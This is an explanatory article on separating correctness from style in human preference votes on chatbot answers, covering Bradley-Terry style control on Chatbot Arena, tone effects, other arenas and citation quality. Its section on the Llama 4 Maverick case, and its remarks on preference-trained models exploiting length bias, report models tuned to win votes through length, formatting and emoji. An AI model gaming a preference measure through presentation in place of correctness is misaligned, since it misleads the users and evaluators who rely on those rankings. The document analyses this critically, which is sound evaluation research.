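# How much of a human preference label reflects correctness and how much reflects style

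## What a preference label records and what a share of it can mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer most requests in free text, which is hard to grade automatically. Developers and researchers therefore ask people to compare answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The record of that choice is a preference label, also called a vote. Public leaderboards rank models by these labels, and companies train models on them.

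A preference label records which answer a person preferred, and sometimes by how much, but not why. The person may have chosen an answer because it was right, because it was longer or better laid out, or because its tone was more agreeable. Several kinds of study try to separate these contributions. Their results depend on how people produced the labels and on which meaning of "how much" the studies use.

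### How people produce the labels

On an arena, a public platform where users compare answers from two anonymous models, the voter also writes the prompt. Chatbot Arena, among the most cited, began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any request, and the platform shows answers from two models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so nobody can vote on a model's reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

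The platform gives voters no criteria, so each voter decides whether to check any facts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose a simple comparison because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people.

Paid annotation is quite different. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a scale from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified their rating in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check claims but could not use a language model. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity, and length and complexity of language last. Under the guidelines, length should have no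 direct effect on the ranking in most cases, but annotators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Even these instructions leave the label ambiguous. Annotators should choose "much better", the strongest rating on the scale, either when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake or when the two answers differ greatly in readability and formatting.

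The rater may also have had no real view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no stable opinion on. They add that raters can read the same instruction differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They are mostly concerned with value-laden judgments such as harmfulness. When one answer is plainly better, they expect the label to reflect a stable preference.

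### Where the labels go

The most visible use is ranking. Chatbot Arena converts its votes into one score per model and publishes the order.

Preference labels are also used, less visibly, to train chatbots. Developers fit a reward model, which learns from the labels to predict which answer people would choose, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted rewards. The reward model can learn anything that influenced the raters' choices. Its predictions can also be more certain than the raters were. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found opposed preferences in over 30% of the examples. Standard reward models still scored one answer above the other by about as much on those pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed.

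Researchers also use preference labels to validate LLM judges, language models that score answers or choose the better of two in place of a person. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge's task as predicting which output a human user would prefer. Its test set has 6,858 pairs of websites that models built on request, and it treats the user's vote as the ground truth. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. It treats Chatbot Arena as a "silver standard" for its automatic judge to approximate, and acknowledges that internet users may attend more to surface features than to factuality. In both cases, agreement with voters is evidence that the judge identifies correct answers only to the extent that the votes reflect correctness.

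### Correctness, style, and what lies between

Correctness is whether an answer's claims, reasoning and result are right, regardless of how the answer presents them. Style is how it presents them: length, formatting, tone and assertiveness. The list of style features differs from study to study.

Some properties, such as completeness, don't fit well under either correctness or style. An answer that names three of a drug's five common side effects contains no false statement, yet most readers would call it worse in substance than one that names all five. The fuller answer is also longer. The HelpSteer3 guidelines put completeness and correctness on a single axis, but that choice applies only to that dataset.

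Clarity causes a similar problem. The same guidelines make it a separate axis that includes formatting. But if the prompt asked for a table and the answer has a bulleted list, that counts against correctness, as a failure to follow instructions.

Hedging is perhaps the hardest feature to classify as correctness or style. One example in the guidelines concerns how many times Spain had won the European football championship, after a recent win had made the old figure wrong. An answer with the old figure loses marks for correctness unless it adds that the figure holds as of July 2021, so the qualifier there is part of getting the answer right. In other answers, a similar phrase may only add a cautious tone and give the reader no information.

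Wang and colleagues searched annotators' written justifications for words they linked to different qualities. Words linked to correctness appeared in 49.4% of the justifications, words linked to coherence in 49.5%, and words linked to verbosity in 31.2%. These percentages depend on how the words were assigned. "Complete" and "missing" are on the correctness list, while "comprehensive" and "thorough" are on the verbosity list, so two annotators who made the same observation could be counted in different categories. The categories also overlap, and their percentages add up to more than 100, so the 49.4% doesn't mean that half of preference is about correctness.

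### The Bradley-Terry model and how to read a coefficient

Most studies of votes start from the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per model. If model A has score $\beta_A$ and model B has score $\beta_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Many reward models use the same formula but score each answer rather than the language model that wrote it.

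The regression can take further terms. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two answers in some style feature, such as the amount of bold text:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\Delta)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the style coefficient, the estimated association between that feature and winning, given the other terms in the regression. Chatbot Arena adjusts its rankings for style by adding such terms, a method called style control.

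Studies often report a style coefficient as a change in odds, which are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text (roughly, a typical difference) was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for four other formatting features.

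An even contest has odds of 1. Raising the odds by 19% makes them 1.19, which corresponds to a probability of 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54%. The answer with more bold text would therefore win about 54 of 100 otherwise even contests instead of 50. This is a gain of about 4 percentage points, not 19, and it does not mean that 19% of voters chose on the basis of bold text. The gain is smaller when one answer is already far ahead. For example, the same coefficient raises a 90% chance of winning to 91.5%.

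The figure for bold text also depends on the other terms in the regression. It was 27% when Zilinskas and colleagues fitted bold text as the only formatting feature, and it fell to 11% when they added length and several measures of language, on a slightly smaller set of votes. Answers with more bold text tend to be longer and to contain more lists, and the regression has to divide the effect these features share, so none of the three figures is the true contribution of bold text.

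### Why "how much is correctness" has no single answer

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9), both are wrong on 1%, and exactly one is right on the remaining 18%.

If voters always chose the right answer when only one was right, they would decide just 18% of their votes between these models on correctness. In the other 82% of pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the votes must depend on something else. If both models were only 60% accurate, exactly one would be right in 48% of pairs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The share of votes decided on correctness would then rise from 18% to 48%, even though the voters had not changed.

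So the share depends on the models and the prompts as well as on the voters. If two models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the share is at most 50%, and it falls as their accuracy rises above 50%. It is lower still if the models tend to fail on the same questions. Style could therefore explain more of the votes among strong models than among weak ones even if voters had not become more superficial.

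Many real prompts, such as requests for a poem, have no right answer, and long answers are rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators are supposed to weigh errors by their impact rather than their number, so an answer that names the right winner of a tournament but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names the wrong winner.

### Three questions that studies answer

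Suppose next that the ideal voters choose the correct answer when exactly one is correct, and the longer answer otherwise. Suppose also that length is unrelated to correctness. Three reasonable measurements of how much these voters care about length give very different results.

| | Both models 90% accurate | Both models 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one answer is right | 18% of pairs | 48% of pairs |
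| The longer answer wins | 91% of votes | 76% of votes |
| Making the shorter answer the longer one flips the vote | 82% of pairs | 52% of pairs |
| Voters choose the wrong answer when exactly one is right | 0% | 0% |

(The 91% comes from the 82% of pairs that length decides, plus half of the 18% that correctness decides, since the right answer is the longer one half the time.)

In the example, length predicts votes almost perfectly and correctness rather poorly, even though no voter puts length above correctness. For *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used software to find features that distinguish answers in real data, then tested how well those features predict the labels. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly drawn win above a randomly drawn loss; guessing scores 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average, against 0.766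 for a reward model. Movva and colleagues caution that a predictive feature need not have influenced anyone. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so correctness could have little effect on the labels they studied.

A real association can also add little to predictive accuracy. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language measures to their formatting features, their regression correctly classified 64.2% of votes, up from 63.5%. Yet one of the new measures, variety of vocabulary, was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning per standard deviation.

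The cleanest way to measure the causal effect of formatting or length on votes is to change that feature of an answer, leave the content alone, and see whether people choose differently. Regressions on existing votes can only approximate this experiment, and only under assumptions about what else differs between the answers.

Votes alone can't show how often voters pick the wrong answer when exactly one is right. Measuring that requires an independent source of truth, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or an expert who checks the facts. Chiang and colleagues came close when they had graduate students relabel some Chatbot Arena battles, fact-checking each for three to five minutes. The students agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of pairs, and with each other on 79% in one set of battles and 90% in another. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between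 those ranges to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and the students' own disagreements mostly to prompts without a true answer. This is evidence that voters miss errors, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the agreement figures mix pairs in which one answer was wrong with pairs in which both were acceptable.

A study can give a sound answer to one of these questions without answering the others. In the invented example, readers who saw only the 91% would think accuracy hardly matters to these voters, and those who saw only the 0% would not learn that almost every vote follows length.

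### Length as confounder and as mediator

A regression alone cannot establish what causes a preference. Longer answers, for example, win more often, but this could happen for several reasons.

A confounder is a factor that affects both the feature and the vote, and so distorts the association between them. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give an example in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step will produce a longer answer, and on a reasoning question it will often produce a better one. Voters who cared only about the result would then choose longer answers more often, and length would appear to affect their votes even though it had not.

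A mediator is a factor through which quality affects the vote. Length is a mediator for the answer that lists all five side effects, because the extra sentences make it more complete and therefore better. Cutting it to its rival's length would remove some of what makes it better.

Holding length fixed treats all of these cases alike. Suppose that half of all longer answers are more complete and half are merely padded, and that voters reward completeness and ignore padding. The coefficient for length will still be positive, because length is correlated with completeness. Adjusting for length then takes away credit that the complete answers deserved. If voters had rewarded the padding instead, the same adjustment would have been appropriate. Zilinskas and colleagues note that controlling for length in their own regression can remove a useful signal of quality along with any bias.

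Dubois and colleagues illustrate the case for the adjustment with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They call length an "undesirable mediator" and ask what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long. When they told one version of GPT-4 to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. One sentence in the prompt could therefore move the score by about 41 points, which makes the unadjusted score a poor measure of a model. The adjustment narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

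Part of those 41 points may have been deserved, though, since asking for detail can add real content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the judge's figures with those of human raters on three sets of GPT-4 answers. Humans preferred the concise set to the baseline in only 10.8% of comparisons, while the judge's figure was 16.0% unadjusted and 35.2% after controlling for length. For a set meant to be higher quality, the human figure was 66.7%, and the judge's was 70.2% unadjusted and 49.4% after controlling for length. Both times, the adjustment moved the judge's figure further from the human one. The adjustment may be removing credit for content, but it is also possible that the human raters share the judge's preference for length, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

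The hypothetical equal-length comparison has two further problems. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that it requires some answers of comparable length in the data, a condition that statisticians call positivity and that AlpacaEval does not check. If a model never writes briefly, its score at equal length is an extrapolation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts have no well-defined expected length. In its experiments, asking a model for longer or shorter answers moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so the adjustment had not entirely removed the effect of length.

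### Whether presentation belongs to quality

Behind the statistics is a disagreement about what a good answer is.

On one view, presentation is part of quality. People read answers to use them, and a relevant step is easier to find under a heading than in a long paragraph. Li and colleagues wrote that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", even as they built the tool for separating the two. The HelpSteer3 guidelines explicitly tell annotators to prefer answers that formatting makes more readable. On this view, a ranking that holds formatting fixed penalises models for doing part of their job well.

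The other view is that presentation is a bias. The strongest reason for this view is that any developer can easily add bold text and an extra paragraph without making any claim more accurate. Dubois and colleagues argue that length may predict human preference at first but stop doing so once developers optimise for the metric. In their results, the open models that had been through preference training dropped the most places when length was held fixed, a pattern the researchers consider consistent with models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. A neat layout may also lead voters to trust an answer they should have checked, which would matter most for voters who overlook factual errors.

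Zilinskas and colleagues found that models which format more also have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because stronger models organise their answers better or because formatting itself wins votes. The researchers conclude that they cannot determine from their data how much each explanation contributes.

Whether preference labels should reflect readability depends partly on what they are for. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public has good reason to count readability, while someone who wants a judge to catch false statements has good reason to exclude it, even if voters sincerely like it. Readers also differ in what they find readable. In the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, verbosity played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. If length is a form of quality, an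 extra paragraph can still improve an answer for some readers and make it worse for others.

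## Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, tied with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place on Chatbot Arena. The tie did not match many users' experience of the two models. Li and colleagues, who worked on the platform, suspected that length and formatting explained part of the result, so they published a second ranking that controlled for both. They kept the original ranking beside it, so people who count presentation as part of quality could still use it.

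### How the adjustment works

In the ordinary ranking, each vote becomes a row of data with one column per model. The column for the model shown on the left holds 1, the one for the model on the right holds −1, and the rest hold 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The Bradley-Terry regression then fits the model scores to these rows.

Style control adds four columns to each row that hold the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. Length is a count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The other three are counts of Markdown elements, the typed symbols that a website turns into formatting.

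A raw difference in length would be a poor measure, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Li and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the total:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

If answer A has 500 tokens and answer B has 520, the result is −20 / 1,020, or about −0.02. If A has 20 tokens and B has 40, it is −20 / 60, or about −0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but the second one counts about 17 times as much. (Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses a different formula, which depends only on the raw gap and would treat the two pairs alike.)

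The formula suits length better than formatting. If the other answer has no headers, an answer with one header gets a value of 1 / 1 and an answer with ten gets 10 / 10, which is the same.

Li and colleagues then normalise each ratio so that the four coefficients are comparable, but they don't say how. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a typical difference. The conversions below assume that they did this.

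Since every model has its own score, the style coefficients come mainly from variation within match-ups. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats GPT-4o-mini more often on prompts where its answer is longer than usual relative to GPT-4o-mini's, the length coefficient rises. When a model usually writes more than its opponents, its score drops by roughly its average lead in length multiplied by this coefficient, and a terse model's score rises in the same way.

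### What the coefficients were

The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, lists the coefficients for three versions of the regression. (LMSYS is the research group that started the platform.)

| Style terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
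| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The length coefficient of 0.249 multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28, so an answer one unit longer would win about 56 of 100 otherwise even contests. An answer with the same advantage in lists would win fewer than 51. Li and colleagues conclude that length is the dominant style factor and that formatting is secondary.

Without length in the regression (middle row), the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large and the one for bold is almost three times as large. As with bold text on Compar:IA, the features overlap and the regression splits their shared effect among them, so a small coefficient for lists doesn't mean that voters are indifferent to lists.

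### Which models moved

None of the models in the 2024 rankings is current, and their positions matter now only because they show how much the adjustment changed the rankings. Hard prompts are a category of more demanding requests that made up about a third of the platform's prompts in late 2025.

| Model | Overall, unadjusted | Length held fixed | Formatting held fixed | Both held fixed | Hard prompts, unadjusted | Hard prompts, both held fixed |
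|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The first four models in the table and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash shared sixth place before the adjustment. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. Both rankings used the same votes, so voters had rated these models about equally, but seemingly for quite different reasons.

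In Li and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, ranked sixth overall both before and after the full adjustment and gained one place on hard prompts. These results give little support to their statement that the model rose substantially.

Claude 3 Opus ranked fourteenth with length held fixed, eighth with formatting held fixed and tenth with both. Controlling for formatting moved it much further than controlling for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's shift depends on how it writes as well as on the coefficient. A model that writes answers of ordinary length with little formatting will gain almost nothing from controlling for length and a good deal from controlling for formatting.

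So a model's style-controlled rank depends on which features the analysis controls for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". They suggest that a longer list could include words associated with refusals, or features that a model extracts automatically.

### Emoji and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the list of style features. They had noticed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and wanted to know whether this improved the models' ranking.

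Chen and colleagues counted emoji, but to measure tone they gave each full conversation to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and asked it to sort the chatbot's tone into one of five classes. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic. They told the model to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was pleasant. They report no check of its labels against human ones.

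Tone was associated with winning, though much less than length was. In the full regression, the coefficient for length was 0.238, compared with 0.029 for very positive answers, 0.015 for positive ones, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones. The number of emoji made almost no difference once tone was in the regression (−0.004), so emoji were probably not what helped the more expressive models.

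Chen and colleagues also fitted a version with only emoji and tone. Four of the five tone coefficients were larger there, and adding length and formatting shrank them by between 17% and 44%. Cheerful answers apparently also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. (The fifth, for very negative answers, was close to zero in both versions.)

xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking when style, tone and emoji were held fixed. Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose noticeably.

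Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a general preference for emotional expression, and suggest that voters may find neutral answers disengaged, especially on creative or open-ended tasks.

However, these win rates don't control for anything else. If the newer models are both more expressive and more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone. The regression coefficients are better evidence because they at least control for answer length and which models wrote the answers.

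Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from users who ask for negative answers, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer a model that complies to one that deflects.

That is plausible, but the samples in another copy of the post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, suggest a second explanation. The "very negative" sample is a blunt but correct answer rather than a roast. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The "negative" sample is a riddle about a girl named Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The model answers that she has seven sisters, when she has one. The "neutral" sample is also wrong. The user wanted a ten-word sentence in which each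 word is one letter longer than the last, and the model wrote nine words that don't follow the pattern.

Some very negative answers may therefore win because they correct a false premise. A handful of samples can't establish how often that happens, but they do illustrate a gap in the analysis, since the regression accounts for the tone of the Sally answer but not for its being wrong.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

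The experimental Maverick that fell in Chen and colleagues' ranking was already notorious. Meta had released its Llama 4 models at the start of that month. A version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the leaderboard, but the version people could download was a different one.

The platform, by then called LMArena, responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The platform changed its leaderboard policy as a result.

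Meta did not dispute the customisation. AiNews quotes a spokesperson who called the model "a chat optimized version we experimented with" that also did well on the arena. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule had specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not state that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away.

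LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's 11 April post ranking it 32nd. AiNews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

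Style alone may not explain the 30-place difference between the two versions, since Meta's additional tuning could have changed what the model said as well as how it said it. The published battles can't settle this because LMArena released them before the downloadable version joined the leaderboard, so they include no battles between the two versions. Chen and colleagues' result is somewhat better evidence that style played a part, since the experimental version lost ground when they held style fixed.

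The case shows that a developer can tune a model for these votes and rank much higher as a result. A developer might also do this unintentionally. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test pre-release variants on its voters under codenames, and a variant's score joins the public leaderboard if the company releases it. A company that keeps the variant voters like best is selecting for whatever wins votes, including style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform, reports that providers' top scores appear to correlate with how many models they release. That would be consistent with such selection, though larger companies may simply release more models and better ones.

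Since September 2025, the platform has marked scores as "preliminary" for models that it tested anonymously. It removes the label once enough people have voted on a model after its release.

### How Arena ranks models now

Style control has gone from an optional extra to the standard ranking on LMArena, which is now called Arena. In early 2025 it was still a secondary column. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face shows a preview of Grok-3 first in the main ranking and third with style control. When LMArena relaunched its site in May 2025, it described style control as one of the site's features.

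By late August 2025, style control had become the default. In a *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for 26 August, Arena announced that the leaderboard for models with web search would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry", an exception that only makes sense if other leaderboards defaulted to style control. The changelog starts in mid-July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so the switch most likely happened between late May and mid-July. LLM Reference, an independent site that tracks leaderboards, still listed the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in late October 2026.

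Style control doesn't cover every Arena leaderboard. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without it, but publishes only one version of its web development, image and video leaderboards.

The calculation is still a Bradley-Terry regression with extra terms. Arena has published the code as a package, *Arena-Rank*, which anyone can run on the votes the platform releases. The main changes since 2024 are to the regression's input data. Arena now gives battles less weight the more often they appear, so that models with few votes count fairly. It drops repeated prompts beyond a limit, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which the user tries to identify the model. It also excludes users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

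Chen and colleagues said they would soon add sentiment control to every category, but Arena doesn't list its style features in the FAQ, so it's unclear whether the current style terms include tone.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to control for two biases unrelated to formatting, adding a term to the regression for each. It had begun to interrupt some ordinary chats with a battle between two models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

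The regression's position term is easier to defend than its length term. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better, so removing that advantage loses nothing of value. The second bias is more like length. A model from the same company may win because its style is familiar, or because it continues the earlier conversation more coherently, which a voter could reasonably reward.

### What the adjusted score measures

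The regression uses only model identities, features of presentation or context, and votes. It includes no labels for whether an answer is correct. Style control removes the part of the vote associated with length and formatting, but the remaining preference still combines correctness with other qualities, such as wit, willingness to comply with a request, and confident phrasing, unless one of the regression's features captures them. LMArena has described this work as a way to break preference down into "tone, helpfulness, formatting, and emotional resonance", which does not list accuracy separately.

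Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 80%, and their answers are written in the same style. If voters never check whether the answers are correct, each model wins half the time. There are no style differences for style control to adjust for, so the two models still get equal scores.

Now suppose that voters catch every error. Only the better model is right on 18% of questions (0.9 × 0.2), and only the weaker model on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). If the remaining 74% of votes split evenly, a ten-point gap in accuracy gives the better model a win rate of 55%. In the 2024 regression, one unit of extra length is associated with a win rate of about 56%. Removing the length effect is worthwhile if the extra length is padding. But an adjusted win rate of 55% could come from a large difference in accuracy or a small difference in charm, and there is no way to tell which from the votes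 alone.

The adjustment can also be too large if longer answers tend to be better, for example because a model writes more on the prompts it can answer best. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for length, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge it for positive tone.

Another limitation is that each leaderboard has one coefficient per feature, whatever the prompt. Extra length probably helps an essay and hurts an answer to a request for a phone number, but the regression applies the average effect to both. Arena found that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default on the search leaderboard. That decision is evidence that such differences are large enough to matter.

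In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed running randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. There is no sign that Arena has run them. Its current copy of the post still describes the trials as a plan, and its changelog, which covers July 2025 to late October 2026, doesn't mention any. The most similar change in the changelog is the scheme behind the two bias terms. Since March 2026, this scheme has turned a tenth of direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It randomises which models people compare, but not the style of the answers.

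## Other arenas, and whether adjusted rankings measure capability better

A data company, the French government and two groups of researchers have used the same kind of regression to analyse votes from arenas other than Chatbot Arena's main one. Longer answers won more often in all four arenas. Two of the studies also compared their rankings with capability benchmarks, which score models without using arena votes. Those comparisons offer some evidence on whether adjusted rankings measure capability better.

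### Length, formatting and waiting time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat application. During a conversation, the application occasionally offers the user two answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from another model. The user can decline the comparison before seeing either answer. After the vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer.

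The regression has three style terms: the differences between the two answers in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Before any adjustment, when one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%, with the rest ties. These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers, so some of the gap may come from the models rather than from length.

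The effect of length on votes seems to depend on the request. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied over 12,000 votes from a separate tab of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web before answering. The length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts but 0.156 on prompts that asked for a specific fact. A single coefficient for a whole leaderboard hides this difference.

In Showdown, slower answers unexpectedly won more often. Scale AI suggests that users dislike waiting but subconsciously take a delay as a sign of deeper thought. It also warns that a variable missing from the regression could explain the pattern.

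Some models do hidden reasoning before they answer, which takes time. On Showdown, the "thinking" versions of Anthropic's Claude models beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. If the reasoning that causes the delay also improves the answer, holding loading time fixed can remove credit for a better answer, just as holding length fixed can.

The table gives the ranks of six of Showdown's 13 models. Models can share a rank, because a model's rank depends only on how many competitors are clearly ahead of it.

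| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time held fixed | Length held fixed | Markdown held fixed | All three held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and did worse when length was held fixed. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without Markdown through its API, and Scale AI showed users that output unchanged. Holding Markdown fixed moved o3 from ninth to fifth, a reasonable correction for what looks like a technical quirk. With all three features held fixed, however, it was ninth again.

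Showdown's prompts also limit how often correctness can decide a vote, since two strong models will often both answer correctly. Most of the prompts need no more than a school or undergraduate education to answer, according to an automatic classifier, and only 4.0% are reasoning tasks.

### Citations that do not support the claim

The models in Search Arena cite web pages, and answers with more citations won more often (a regression coefficient of 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues tested whether this depended on the quality of the citations. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and judge whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the regression.

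Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If one unit is again a typical difference, either kind would raise a 50% win rate to about 57%. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not distinguishable from zero.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence voters. This is plausible, since a reader who doesn't open the links can't tell a supporting page from an irrelevant one. But a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true, and the analysis groups true claims with badly chosen links together with invented ones. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, so voters may partly be rewarding thoroughness. The result for contradictions is even harder to interpret, because 800 conversations may contain too few of them to reveal an effect.

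The type of source also mattered. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often (−0.071). In one example, a user asked about sports news, and an answer citing a news outlet with more recent information beat one citing Wikipedia. The voter may have chosen it because it was more up to date.

In a separate comparison, Miroyan and colleagues entered one Gemini model in the ordinary text arena both with and without web search, and hid the searching version's citations. Over 544 battles, voters had no clear preference: 143 chose the searching version, 156 chose the other and 245 declared a tie. On requests for a specific fact, though, they preferred the searching version (p = 0.012). Since voters couldn't see the citations, they probably preferred the content of its answers. The evidence is modest, because this was one of several categories tested. On text-processing tasks such as summarising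 and translating, votes leaned towards the version without search (p = 0.077), which used lists and headings more often on those tasks.

### How overlapping features share the credit

On Compar:IA, the coefficients of features besides bold text also depend on what else is in the regression. Zilinskas and colleagues started from 137,293 decisive (non-tied) votes on French-language prompts and ranked 116 models.

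They first reconstructed the text each user had seen when voting. In 11.2% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so analyzing the complete conversation would have meant explaining the vote partly by formatting the voter had not yet seen.

They measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, as well as formatting and length. Their main measure of variety is the share of distinct words in a sliding 50-word window, averaged over the answer. It barely depends on the answer's length, unlike a simple count of distinct words.

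The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
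| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

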